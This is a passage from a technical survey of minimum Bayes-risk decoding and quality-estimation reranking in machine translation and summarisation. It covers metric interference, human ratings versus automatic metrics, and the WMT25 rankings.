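MBR decoding keeps candidate B. If candidate A had contained "approved" instead of "rejected", it would have scored 0.73 against each of the others and been chosen, although it would have been false. The method finds what the samples have in common, so it can't correct an error that most of them share.

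Minimum Bayes-risk (MBR) decoding assumes that the samples resemble translations of human quality, as Ohashi, Honda and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the True Distribution Approximation of Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding*. If they do, a candidate's average score against the samples estimates its score against a human reference. MBR decoding therefore tries to maximise the metric's score, whatever that metric measures. *It's MBR All the Way Down* (Bertsch, Xie and colleagues, 2023) points out that if the utility is 1 for identical texts and 0 for all others, MBR decoding looks for the most probable text, as beam search does.

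QE reranking scores each candidate against the source $x$ and keeps the highest:

$$\hat y = \arg\max_{y_i} \; \mathrm{QE}(x, y_i)$$

Reranking needs one evaluation per candidate, as *When is more search useful?* (2026) notes, whereas MBR decoding compares every candidate with every other. For 200 candidates, reranking takes 200 evaluations and MBR decoding takes 39,800. With COMET, MBR decoding takes less computation than these counts suggest, because COMET encodes each text separately. A program can encode the 200 candidates once and then run only the small final network on each pair.

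Combining the two methods also saves time. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) first reranks all candidates with QE metrics, then applies MBR decoding to the best of them. Keeping 20 of 200 candidates would reduce the 39,800 comparisons to 380, plus the 200 QE evaluations needed for reranking.

MBR decoding also works with fewer pseudo-references. In *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026) used COMET to choose among 256 English–German candidates. The COMET score was 75.1 for samples without MBR decoding, 82.3 with four pseudo-references and 83.1 with 256. Four pseudo-references gave nine tenths of the gain with a sixty-fourth of the comparisons.

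### Summaries chosen by ROUGE or BERTScore

Most work on MBR decoding concerns translation, but it applies to any text that a metric can compare. Suzgun and colleagues used MBR decoding with BERTScore under the name "crowd sampling". Bertsch and colleagues tested three utility metrics on CNN/DailyMail with the summariser BART. They used 30 samples at a temperature of 0.5 as candidates and 30 unrestricted samples as pseudo-references. One of the metrics, BEER, was designed for translation.

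| Decoder | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 43.98 | 20.88 | 30.88 | 88.04 |
| Beam search, width 5 | 43.16 | 20.63 | 30.53 | 87.82 |
| MBR with ROUGE-1 | 46.89 | 22.29 | 32.01 | 88.41 |
| MBR with BEER | 46.31 | 22.36 | 32.02 | 88.38 |
| MBR with BERTScore | 46.04 | 22.09 | 32.09 | 88.68 |

Summaries chosen with ROUGE-1 or BERTScore scored highest on the metric used to choose them, but most of the gain also appeared on other metrics. Choosing with BERTScore raised ROUGE-1 by 2.1 points over greedy decoding, compared with 2.9 for choosing with ROUGE-1.

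Length doesn't explain the gain. In a second experiment with 50 samples, the summaries chosen using ROUGE-1 were 12 percent longer than the references. Beam search summaries were 8 or 14 percent longer, depending on the length setting, and scored almost four ROUGE-1 points lower.

Typical wording could explain part of the rise in ROUGE. A summary that shares many words with the other samples contains the words the model uses most often for that article. Those words are also likely to appear in the reference, because BART learned from references in the same collection. MBR decoding may have picked summaries with more of the important content, or just summaries in the collection's usual style. ROUGE would rise in both cases, and the experiment had no human ratings to help distinguish them.

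The result also depends on the candidates. Wiher and colleagues had used BEER for MBR decoding with the same model and articles, but it did worse than beam search. Bertsch and colleagues think this was because of the candidates, which were unrestricted samples and the outputs of other decoders. A paper that reports a score for "MBR" therefore has to specify both how it drew the candidates and which metric it used to choose among them.

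In *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization*, Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026) reranked summaries with FENICE, which checks a summary against its article. They left out the FENICE score for the selected summaries. The score from FIZZ, which works on a similar principle, rose from 39.4 to 55.8 on CNN/DailyMail. The entailment score from MENLI, which compares a summary with a reference, rose only from 4.5 to 6.0. When they selected summaries by MBR decoding with MENLI instead, the MENLI score rose to 11.3 and the FIZZ score to only 47.3. Each metric's score rose more when the summaries were selected with that metric or a similar one. The researchers note that this kind of bias remains largely unexplored in summarisation.

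### Why the winning score is too high

A candidate usually wins partly because it is good and partly because its score is too high for its quality. Suppose a candidate's score $S$ is its quality $Q$ plus an error $E$, where $Q$ and $E$ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score among 20 independent candidates averages 1.87 × 1.41 = 2.64.

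The winner's expected quality is lower. For a candidate with score $s$,

$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid S = s] = \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_E^2}\, s = \frac{s}{2}$$

so the winner's quality averages 1.32. The other half of its score is error.

Now suppose researchers evaluate the winners with a second metric $S' = Q + E'$, whose errors have the same standard deviation and a correlation of $\rho = 0.5$ with those of the first. Its expected score is

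$$\mathbb{E}[S' \mid S = s] = \frac{1 + \rho}{2}\, s = 0.75\, s$$

which gives 1.98 for the winner.

| Measure | Random candidate | Best of 20 by the first metric |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0 | 1.32 |
| Metric that chose | 0 | 2.64 |
| Second metric, errors correlated 0.5 | 0 | 1.98 |
| Second metric, independent errors | 0 | 1.32 |

This illustration assumes 20 independent candidates, normal distributions, and errors unrelated to quality. It is not an estimate for any real metric. It fits QE reranking best, because the same score can be used both to choose a candidate and to evaluate it. MBR decoding chooses candidates using pseudo-references, but the evaluation usually uses a human reference, so some of the metric's errors will differ and the inflation may be smaller.

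This inflation can reverse a comparison. If another decoder's outputs had an average quality of 1.5 and were scored without bias, they would be better than the reranked outputs, but both the metric used for reranking and the related metric would still score the reranked outputs higher, at 2.64 and 1.98. Averaging ten related metrics would not help if each one's errors had a correlation of 0.5 with those of the reranking metric, because each would still give the reranked outputs 1.98 on average.

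Two of the assumptions probably make the illustration too optimistic. Candidates for one sentence often differ little in quality. If the standard deviation of quality were 0.5 instead of 1, the winner would gain 2.09 in score but only 0.42 in quality. Metrics also badly overrate some candidates with rare faults. If one candidate in 100 had a fault that made it outscore every sound candidate, a faulty candidate would win in 18 percent of sentences with 20 samples and in 87 percent with 200, so adding samples would raise the score while making the translations worse.

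### Wrong numbers and names

In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) used this effect to find out what COMET overrates. They trained models for German–English and English–German, drew 100 unrestricted samples per sentence and compared the choices of different metrics. In one example, about a musician who left a band in 1970, a version of chrF chose a translation with the correct year, and COMET chose one with 1980. The researchers found several similar cases in which COMET chose a translation with the wrong number or name although most of the samples had the right one.

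They then checked all the apparent number errors by hand, to exclude harmless changes such as "15:00" for "3 pm". These are the shares of numbers that were really wrong, over both directions:

| Utility metric | Wrong numbers |
|---|---|
| BLEU | 4.4% |
| chrF++ | 4.6% |
| COMET, 2020 model trained on DA | 7.2% |
| COMET, 2021 model trained on MQM | 16.6% |

People's names showed a similar pattern. For English–German, the F1 score for matching the reference's names was 78 percent for a second human translation, 70 for beam search, 62 for MBR with chrF++ and 54 for MBR with the 2020 COMET model. The gap between beam search and MBR with chrF++ suggests that the samples contained more errors than beam search output. The further drop with COMET comes from the choice of metric, since the samples were the same for both metrics.

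This is compatible with an earlier WMT test, in which COMET mostly scored a correct human translation above a copy with swapped numbers. The numbers were the only difference in that test, whereas samples differ in many ways at once. A metric can penalise a wrong number but still give more weight to something less important.

To measure these weights, Amrhein and Sennrich made one change at a time to a human translation and recorded how far its average COMET score against the 100 samples fell. Changes to nouns lowered the score by 0.232 on average, changes to names by 0.068 and changes to numbers by 0.037. Replacing a single digit lowered it by only 0.011 in English–German. A translation with the wrong year could therefore score higher than one with the right year if it had a slightly better noun.

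Poor pseudo-references were only part of the problem. When the researchers altered beam search output and scored it against two human translations instead of samples, every type of change lowered the score more, but changing a noun still lowered it about five times as much as changing a number. The 2021 model was more sensitive to the quality of its references. When it was used to choose the output, the F1 score for numbers in German–English was 82 percent with samples as references and 91 percent with human translations.

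The obvious remedy was to train COMET on such errors. Amrhein and Sennrich added 61,000 translations with altered numbers and names to 640,000 ordinary training examples and lowered their human ratings. With the largest penalty, the retrained model punished changed numbers more than changed nouns, so it passed the test that the original had failed. It also chose better translations, but only slightly:

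| Output | Numbers, German–English | Numbers, English–German | Names, German–English | Names, English–German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 95.9 | 95.7 | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| MBR with chrF++ | 91.2 | 93.4 | 67.6 | 62.4 |
| MBR with COMET (2020) | 90.3 | 89.1 | 65.3 | 54.2 |
| MBR with retrained COMET | 92.7 | 90.2 | 66.5 | 60.5 |

Retrained COMET overtook chrF++ only on German–English numbers and stayed behind beam search in every case. Increasing the share of artificial examples beyond 10 percent didn't improve its sensitivity. The researchers suspect that the underlying encoder, XLM-R, has very similar vectors for different numbers and for different rare names, which later training may not be able to separate.

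Retraining raised COMET's system-level correlation with human ratings by an average of only 0.006. A metric's treatment of numbers can therefore change greatly with almost no effect on this correlation, the usual measure of its validity, because ordinary systems make few errors in numbers.

These experiments used one language pair, older COMET models and fairly weak translation models. Ohashi and colleagues report that COMET-22 handles wrong numbers and names better. The error rates may therefore be lower today, but the method still works for finding other faults. Amrhein and Sennrich also noticed reversed meanings and nonsensical German compounds in the translations selected using COMET, though they did not count them.

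### Metric interference

Some comparisons between MBR decoding and beam search use the same metric to choose outputs and to evaluate them. Ohashi and colleagues did so in a study of which samples make the best pseudo-references. With COMET-22 as the utility metric, their English–Russian translations had a COMET-22 score of 88.6. Beam search scored 85.7, and so did an ensemble of models that had won WMT's 2019 contest. This does not establish that MBR decoding translated better than the contest winner, because its translations were chosen using the same metric that was used to score them.

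Pombal and colleagues call the problem metric interference. It is direct when a metric picks the output, and indirect when it shapes the model, for example by selecting the training data. To measure direct interference, they took Tower-v2, a language model specialised in translation, in its 7-billion-parameter version. They drew 20 epsilon samples per sentence and applied MBR decoding with four metrics. These are the English–Chinese results, where MetricX is better when lower:

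| Decoder | chrF | BLEU | COMET-22 | BLEURT | COMETKiwi | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 43.23 | 44.46 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 1.40 |
| MBR with chrF | 43.45 | 43.97 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 | 1.42 |
| MBR with BLEU | 42.99 | 44.34 | 87.17 | 72.79 | 81.08 | 1.43 |
| MBR with COMET-22 | 39.75 | 40.21 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 1.30 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 38.91 | 39.14 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 1.29 |

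MBR with COMET and MBR with BLEURT each had a clear lead on the metric used to choose their outputs, but scored slightly below greedy decoding on the other's metric. A researcher who reported only COMET-22 would conclude that MBR with COMET was best and MBR with BLEURT worst, and reporting only BLEURT would reverse the two. BLEU was an exception, since MBR with BLEU scored below greedy decoding even on BLEU.

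With greedy decoding, the 70-billion-parameter version of Tower-v2 scored 87.32 on COMET-22, only 0.10 more than the smaller model. Changing the decoder raised the score more than ten times as much as this tenfold increase in model size did.

English–Chinese had the most extreme results of the four directions. In the other three, choosing outputs with COMET-22 raised the COMET-22 score by 1.3 points for English–German and by 0.7 for both German–English and Chinese–English, while chrF fell by 0.9 to 1.3. In these three directions, outputs chosen with BLEURT also scored higher than greedy output on COMET-22, and outputs chosen with COMET-22 scored higher than greedy output on BLEURT.

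The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. In translation experiments, Soetedjo and colleagues compared MBR decoding with plain epsilon samples from a much smaller model. Choosing with COMET raised COMET by 8.0 points, COMETKiwi by 4.9, BLEURT by 3.3 and chrF by 0.5, and lowered BLEU by 0.5. Single samples are often poor, so choosing among 256 of them can produce a large real improvement. Greedy decoding is a stronger baseline, so more of an apparent gain over it may be metric error.

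### Related metrics and LLM judges

A common precaution is to choose outputs with one metric and evaluate them with another. To test this, Pombal and colleagues compared changes in COMET-22 and chrF on individual segments. When they replaced greedy outputs from the smaller Tower model with greedy outputs from the larger one, the two metrics moved in the same direction in over 70 percent of segments. When they replaced greedy decoding with MBR using COMET-22, the figure was about 63 percent. In roughly a third of segments COMET-22 rose while chrF fell, and where chrF stayed the same, COMET-22 rose by almost two points on average.

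Most segments therefore looked much as they would have without interference, and a minority caused the conflict between the averages. Choosing translations with BLEURT distorted COMET-22 scores in the same way, but less. The two metrics' scores for translations of the same sentence have a Spearman correlation of 0.75. Some of that correlation reflects real quality, and some probably reflects shared errors, because both metrics were trained on similar ratings. Kovacs et al. (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, likewise found that neural metrics overrate translations chosen with other neural metrics.

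LLM judges also favoured translations they had been used to select. On Chinese–English, MBR decoding with Prometheus 2, a 7-billion-parameter judge, raised that judge's rating from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET-22 fell from 81.6 to 80.8 and chrF from 49.8 to 47.0. Another judge, InstructScore, showed the same pattern. Both are far weaker than the judges that led WMT's rankings in 2025 and 2026. A more accurate judge should cause less inflation, but still some. In the illustration above, halving the standard deviation of the errors reduces the excess from 1.32 to 0.42.

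### A weaker effect through training data

Interference can also begin before decoding. Pombal and colleagues trained a small language model, Gemma-2B, on 80,000 translations from a pool of 10 million. They picked these at random or took the ones that a QE metric rated highest. For English–Chinese, the resulting models scored as follows (the xCOMET and MetricX figures are from versions without a reference):

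| Training data chosen by | chrF | COMET-22 | COMETKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 24.4 | 76.8 | 67.8 | 69.5 | 3.93 |
| COMETKiwi | 26.6 | 79.3 | 73.0 | 73.2 | 2.59 |
| xCOMET | 26.1 | 77.5 | 68.5 | 74.8 | 3.30 |
| MetricX | 24.0 | 78.7 | 72.1 | 73.8 | 2.44 |

Each QE metric gave its highest score to the model trained on its own selection. But filtering improved scores on nearly all the metrics, including chrF in two cases out of three. On German–English and Chinese–English, however, the model trained on COMETKiwi's selection came first on every metric, including xCOMET and MetricX.

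In one English–German case, filtering with xCOMET raised the xCOMET score from 61.2 to 63.0, while COMET-22 fell from 69.3 to 65.5 and chrF from 50.8 to 39.6. Indirect interference is usually weaker, probably because the metric is not used to choose the final output, but one metric's score can still rise when most others clearly fall.

If a model was trained on data selected with COMETKiwi, all its decoders share that influence, so much of it should cancel out when they are compared with each other. But interference from MBR decoding or QE reranking affects only the decoder that uses the metric.

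### MintAdjust

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MintAdjust, which replaces the interfering metric's score with one predicted from other metrics. To correct COMET-22, they first take translations that no metric has chosen, such as greedy outputs, and score them with COMET-22, chrF, COMETKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX. They then train a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the COMET-22 score from the other four. For the output of MBR decoding, they compute only those four scores and use the forest's prediction in place of the COMET-22 score. If COMET-22 gives a translation 0.90 but translations with similar scores on the other metrics usually get 0.86, the corrected score is about 0.86.

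The method needs human ratings only for testing. The researchers tested it on WMT's 2024 contest, in which a version of Tower-v2 chose its outputs with COMET. Automatic metrics ranked this version first in all 11 language pairs, but human raters did not. The table gives each metric's agreement with raters on pairs of systems that include Tower-v2, and on the pairs that compare it with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Pro.

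| Metric | SPA, all pairs | SPA, strongest systems | Segment-level accuracy, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 | 0.455 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 | 0.487 |
| COMET-22 | 0.828 | 0.678 | 0.496 |
| MintAdjust | 0.828 | 0.685 | 0.496 |
| Average of four metrics, rescaled per segment | 0.819 | 0.676 | 0.498 |

MintAdjust had the highest SPA in both columns, but it led uncorrected COMET-22 by only 0.0001 over all pairs and 0.007 against the strongest systems. The second figure comes from only 32 pairs, three in most languages. Interference can also leave SPA almost unchanged, because an inflated score does not lower SPA if the other system is far behind or was correctly ranked lower anyway. COMET-22 did better than MetricX here even though COMET-22 had been used to choose the outputs, so switching to MetricX alone would not have helped.

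Results varied by language. For English–Japanese, the correction raised SPA from 0.548 to 0.602. For English–Ukrainian, it lowered SPA from 0.814 to 0.715.

Other versions did better. The best of 18 combinations trained the forest on all the other contest systems, used only metrics with references, and reached an SPA of 0.866. However, the researchers compared the combinations on the same human ratings, and picking the best one afterwards inflates its result for the same reason that picking the best candidate does. The figure shows room for improvement, but a fair estimate would need new ratings.

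The method's main limitation is that the metrics it uses as inputs are biased too. Pombal and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the biases of several metrics to dilute one another. That should work for errors that differ between metrics, but if COMET-22, xCOMET and MetricX all overrate a certain kind of translation, the forest will predict a high score for it. Including a lexical metric could help because it makes different errors. However, the versions that used only lexical metrics were much less accurate, with an SPA of 0.60 to 0.65.

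Another remedy changes how the output is chosen instead of how it is evaluated. Soetedjo and colleagues put the metric's scores for all pairs of candidates and pseudo-references in a matrix and approximate it by its one to three strongest patterns, treating the rest as noise. MBR decoding then uses the smoothed scores. With BLEURT as the utility metric and one pattern kept, BLEURT fell by 1.0 point while BLEU rose by 0.6 and COMET by 0.1. With COMET as the utility metric and 256 pseudo-references, no score changed by more than 0.2. A bias such as giving little weight to numbers affects every comparison, so it would probably be part of the strong patterns and remain after smoothing.

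### Freer wording or worse translation?

The fall in chrF is weaker evidence against the translations selected with COMET than it looks, because good paraphrases also lower chrF. Pombal and colleagues also note that lexical metrics may be biased against the interfering metric. For English–German, Freitag and colleagues had earlier found that BLEU was higher for beam search than for every variant of MBR decoding, whereas professional translators had the opposite preference.

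Good paraphrases and mistranslations that COMET doesn't penalise both lead to a higher COMET score and a lower chrF. Amrhein and Sennrich found more wrong numbers and names in translations chosen with COMET, and these errors also lower chrF. The higher COMETKiwi and MetricX scores for the English–Chinese translations don't show whether quality improved, because scores from metrics with errors related to COMET's would also rise if the chosen translations were worse.

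A higher chrF does not prove better quality either. Soetedjo and colleagues give an example in which the English source is about a committee that decided to postpone a meeting. MBR decoding with chrF chose a German translation with the verb "postponieren", a Germanised form of the English word that a German reader would find very odd. This translation scored 54.2 on chrF and 76.3 on COMET, while a natural translation with "verschieben" scored 52.8 on chrF and 77.3 on COMET.

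The 2024 contest data suggest that neither chrF nor COMET is reliable in every language. On pairs of systems that included Tower-v2, chrF agreed with human raters better than any other metric in four of the 11 language pairs, including English–Japanese (SPA 0.766, against 0.548 for COMET-22). In the other seven it agreed least. For English–Czech its SPA was 0.307, against 0.998 for COMET-22, so chrF mostly ranked the systems in the wrong order. However, the systems differed in more than their decoders.

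A program can check, without human raters, whether the numbers in each output match those in the source, as Amrhein and Sennrich did. A rise in mismatches after switching to MBR decoding would count against the new output, though output with correct numbers may still contain other errors. The segments in which COMET rises and chrF falls are the most useful for a translator to read, because they show what kind of change COMET rewarded. Those segments are not typical, so estimating the average difference between the decoders also requires ratings of a random sample.

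## Human ratings of outputs chosen or tuned by a metric

In the first studies with human raters, people preferred translations chosen by a learned metric. Later, with a stronger language model, learned metrics still scored such translations above greedy output, but people generally saw no improvement and judged some of them worse. Choosing with several metrics at once did better. In WMT's 2025 contest, automatic metrics ranked one system first in 15 of 16 language pairs, but human raters never ranked it alone in first place.

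### Early results

In *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (2022), Freitag, Grangier and colleagues used BLEURT for MBR decoding between English and German. Expert raters using MQM found the chosen translations significantly better than beam search output, although they had much lower model probability and lower BLEU scores. In *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022), Fernandes and colleagues compared several forms of QE reranking and MBR decoding on four datasets, and human assessments again favoured these methods over beam search. Beam search also received the lowest English–German human ratings in *Epsilon Sampling Rocks*.

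These studies used specialised translation models, whose output raters still placed behind professional human translations. There was plenty of room for improvement.

### Choosing among Gemini's translations

Kovacs et al. repeated the comparison in 2024 with Gemini 1.0 Pro, a general language model from Google. They drew 128 epsilon samples per segment and chose one with a single metric or with a combination of metrics. These are some of the automatic scores for single metrics, averaged over 14 language pairs (lower is better for MetricX):

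| Output | MetricX | xCOMET-XXL | COMET-22 | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1.58 | 82.3 | 85.2 | 77.3 | 57.2 |
| MBR with COMET-22 | 1.40 | 84.7 | 87.4 | 78.1 | 55.3 |
| MBR with xCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | 89.9 | 85.0 | 76.6 | 50.4 |
| MBR with MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 84.9 | 76.6 | 50.3 |
| Reranking with MetricX-QE | 0.90 | 84.4 | 84.4 | 75.6 | 49.3 |
| Reranking with COMETKiwi-XXL | 1.43 | 86.6 | 85.2 | 76.7 | 51.7 |

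All of these methods beat greedy decoding on both MetricX and xCOMET-XXL. A researcher who chose translations with MetricX and evaluated them with xCOMET-XXL as a precaution would have reported a gain of 3.2 points.

Raters then annotated 400 segments in each of six directions: English into German, Hausa, Hindi, Malayalam and Swahili, and Chinese into English. The same rater scored all the versions of a segment, so a strict rater was equally strict with every method. In general, raters did not score the output of any single-metric method above greedy output. They scored four combinations of method and language pair significantly worse, including MBR with MetricX for Chinese–English and reranking with MetricX-QE for English–Malayalam. Chance alone would produce fewer than one significantly worse result in the study's roughly two dozen comparisons with greedy output.

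Human ratings and metric scores disagreed most clearly on outputs chosen with MetricX-QE. Raters judged these outputs worse than greedy output, while six learned metrics, including MetricX, xCOMET-XXL and COMETKiwi, scored them higher. COMET-22 and BLEURT scored them lower, as the raters did.

For the two high-resource directions, the paper gives MQM error points by type of text (lower is better). The last column is the combination of metrics that did best overall:

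| Texts | Greedy | COMET-22 | xCOMET-XXL | MetricX | COMETKiwi-XXL | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German news | 1.95 | 1.99 | 2.52 | 3.47 | 3.74 | 2.16 |
| English–German reviews | 3.66 | 3.90 | 3.11 | 3.30 | 4.07 | 2.81 |
| English–German social media | 1.29 | 1.13 | 1.60 | 1.17 | 1.87 | 1.04 |
| English–German speech | 3.59 | 2.97 | 5.43 | 3.37 | 3.83 | 2.88 |
| Chinese–English news | 3.56 | 3.36 | 3.83 | 3.90 | 4.16 | 3.90 |
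| Chinese–English reviews | 2.28 | 2.45 | 2.83 | 2.93 | 2.62 | 2.06 |
| Chinese–English manuals | 1.70 | 2.01 | 2.28 | 2.60 | 2.21 | 1.58 |

Few of these differences are statistically significant, because each row covers only part of the 400 segments. Still, reranking with COMETKiwi-XXL had more error points than greedy decoding in all seven rows, and MBR with xCOMET-XXL had more in six. MBR with COMET-22 had fewer in three and more in four.

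The extra errors were mostly errors of meaning. On Chinese–English reviews, choosing translations with MetricX cut fluency errors from 0.51 to 0.22 points but raised accuracy errors from 1.23 to 2.36. In one example, a seller says that an item hasn't been shipped yet and can go out in the afternoon. Selection with either MetricX or xCOMET-XXL produced a fluent translation in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock. The rater gave this translation 10 error points for accuracy, while xCOMET-XXL gave it the maximum score of 1.000.

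### Why the newer result differs

Kovacs et al. think the main reason is that translation models have improved. Their raters rated Gemini's greedy output above the professional reference in all six translation directions, and the greedy output had few fluency errors. If choosing outputs by metric used to improve mainly fluency and style, it now has little left to improve, and the errors of meaning it introduces can outweigh the benefit.

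They also point out that MetricX compares a candidate only with the other samples, not with the source, so it gives high scores to fluent invented content that many samples share. This can't be the whole explanation, because COMETKiwi-XXL uses the source and no other samples, and the outputs chosen with it did worse than greedy output on every type of text in the table. Unfamiliar kinds of text, such as speech transcripts, made no clear difference.

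The choice of metric might matter, because the favourable studies of MBR decoding used BLEURT, and Kovacs et al. had no ratings of translations chosen with BLEURT. They doubt that another metric would have done much better. When they simulated MBR decoding by scoring the rated translations against Gemini's 128 samples, BLEURT's scores agreed with the ratings about as well as those of MetricX and xCOMET-XXL. For English–German, though, BLEURT's Kendall correlation of 0.134 tied for the highest of any single metric, while MetricX's was only 0.089. MBR decoding with BLEURT might therefore still have beaten greedy decoding on the language pair where it had worked before.

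The study used one translation model, one sampling method and one rater per translation. A single rater's scores can vary widely, as in the example about the seller, where the rater marked no accuracy errors in a version with "it was not ready yet" but gave 5 error points to one with "it is not yet ready". Averaging over 400 segments removes much of this noise, but the rest could still hide a small real gain, so the results are better evidence against a large benefit than against a small one.

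### Choosing with several metrics

The most successful method in the study ranks every candidate on each metric and keeps the one with the best average rank. Suppose one metric ranks a mistranslation first among 128 candidates and three others rank it 60th. Its average rank is about 45, so it loses to a translation that all four metrics rank 10th.

The best-rated combination included MetricX, MetricX-QE, COMET-22, BLEURT, a few other metrics and four lexical ones. Raters preferred the outputs it chose to greedy output across all languages together (p < 0.001), and it ranked first in every direction except English–Hindi. Because it was the best of several combinations rated, the result slightly overstates its advantage, but a p-value that small would remain significant after correction for five or even ten comparisons.

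Kovacs et al. suggest that each metric is biased towards certain bad translations, and that the other metrics' scores outweigh this bias. For instance, COMET-22 and COMETKiwi-XXL both scored the out-of-stock translation below the greedy one. The lexical metrics may have helped because their errors differ most from those of learned metrics. They weren't obviously necessary, since a version without them had fewer error points than greedy decoding on six of the seven types of text.

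Combining metrics makes automatic evaluation harder, because a decoder that uses nearly every common metric to choose its outputs leaves few for an independent check. Its advantage over greedy decoding is credible because human raters confirmed it.

### How well metrics judge several decoders on one model

The same ratings provide rare direct evidence on a metric's agreement with people when all the translations come from one model. Kovacs et al. report Kendall correlations between the MQM ratings and metric scores computed with the human references:

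| Metric | Chinese–English | English–German | English–Hausa | English–Swahili | English–Hindi | English–Malayalam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| xCOMET-XL | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| BLEURT | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| chrF | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.13 |

COMET-22 averages 0.14 and chrF 0.08. Without ties, these averages would mean that COMET-22 orders about 57 percent of pairs as the raters did and chrF about 54 percent. COMET-22 is ahead in five of the six directions, so chrF's success at ranking separate systems in 2025 and 2026 doesn't seem to carry over to this setting.

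The correlations are low partly because ratings of single segments are noisy and most of the translations had already been selected by some metric. The correlations therefore understate how well a metric can distinguish good from bad randomly sampled translations, and are more relevant to comparing candidates that all look good.

### Reranking up to 1,024 samples

A later study found large gains from a single metric, but it used a different baseline. Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, drew up to 1,024 samples from the Qwen2.5 language models and let COMETKiwi pick one. Four bilingual annotators gave ESA scores to 50 English–Japanese segments for each model size:

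| Model size (billion parameters) | One sample | Best of 1,024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 45.7 | 62.2 | 16.5 |
| 7 | 44.7 | 67.4 | 22.8 |
| 14 | 60.2 | 69.8 | 9.6 |
| 32 | 67.1 | 73.0 | 5.9 |
| 72 | 69.4 | 74.6 | 5.2 |

The human reference scored 73.5. People clearly preferred the reranked translations to a single random sample drawn at a temperature of 1. Such a sample can be a bad translation that greedy decoding would have avoided, especially with a small model. The experiment shows that COMETKiwi can find the better translations in a mixed pool, but not whether they are better than greedy output. The gain also shrinks as the model grows, which fits the view that strong models have less room for improvement.

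Lexical metrics were misleading here. No reranked small model scored higher than a larger one on BLEU or chrF++, but annotators rated the 3-billion-parameter model's reranked translations above single samples from the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models.

How many samples are worth drawing is less clear. For the 7-billion-parameter model on English–Chinese, xCOMET rose from 73.6 with one sample to 77.0 with eight and 79.1 with 1,024, while BLEU rose from 35.2 to 35.8 and then fell to 35.4. The annotators rated only the translations from one and 1,024 samples, so their ratings can't show whether going from eight samples to 1,024 improved the translations or mostly raised the xCOMET score.

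Reranking failed for English–Icelandic. The Qwen models translated poorly into Icelandic and often mixed in words from other languages, such as Chinese. As the number of samples grew, scores on every learned metric rose, while BLEU and chrF++ fell sharply for all models but the largest. Tan and colleagues traced the fall to this mixing. They did not collect human ratings for Icelandic, but Chinese words in an Icelandic sentence are clearly errors.

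### The WMT25 contest

WMT's 2025 contest provides many more human ratings, but its systems differ in much more than their decoders. The organisers first ranked all systems automatically to decide which ones people would rate. For most languages, the ranking combined COMETKiwi-XL, xCOMET-XL, a version of MetricX and two LLM judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A. It did not include COMET-22. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) hoped that mixing several kinds of metric would limit the advantage of systems optimised towards one of them, but warned that learned metrics resemble one another and that some teams had also used LLM judges to improve their systems.

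Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter system, came first in the automatic ranking for every language pair except English–Bhojpuri. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that human raters gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a higher average score in 13 of the 15 pairs that Shy-hunyuan-MT had won automatically. Shy-hunyuan-MT shared the top group for Italian and Korean and came close to it in several other pairs, but it ranked eighth at best for Japanese. For Egyptian Arabic it scored 3.2 out of 100, while GPT-4.1 scored 77.0.

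The metrics overrated the system by ranking it first, but it was still strong for its size, and people rated it best among the small open systems in 10 language pairs.

The scores for English–Czech show which metrics were responsible. (MetricX has its sign reversed, so higher is better throughout.)

| System | COMETKiwi-XL | xCOMET-XL | MetricX | GPT-4.1 as judge | Command A as judge | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
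| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.633 | 0.574 | −6.2 | 91.5 | 83.8 | 88.7 |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 0.658 | 0.639 | −5.5 | 89.4 | 83.7 | 87.1 |
| Command A | 0.609 | 0.524 | −7.6 | 82.5 | 78.2 | 76.4 |
| Laniqo | 0.643 | 0.608 | −6.5 | 69.9 | 67.3 | 66.1 |

Both judges ranked these four systems in the same order as people did, whereas the three learned metrics ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT first and Laniqo above Command A. Laniqo, which used both MBR decoding and QE, had the second-highest xCOMET score of all the English–Czech systems, but raters put it near the bottom of the 20 entries they scored. For Egyptian Arabic, both judges again scored GPT-4.1 above Shy-hunyuan-MT, and the learned metrics again scored it below. GPT-4.1's lead was only 2 to 9 points in the judges' scores, compared with 74 in the human scores.

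### Training or decoding?

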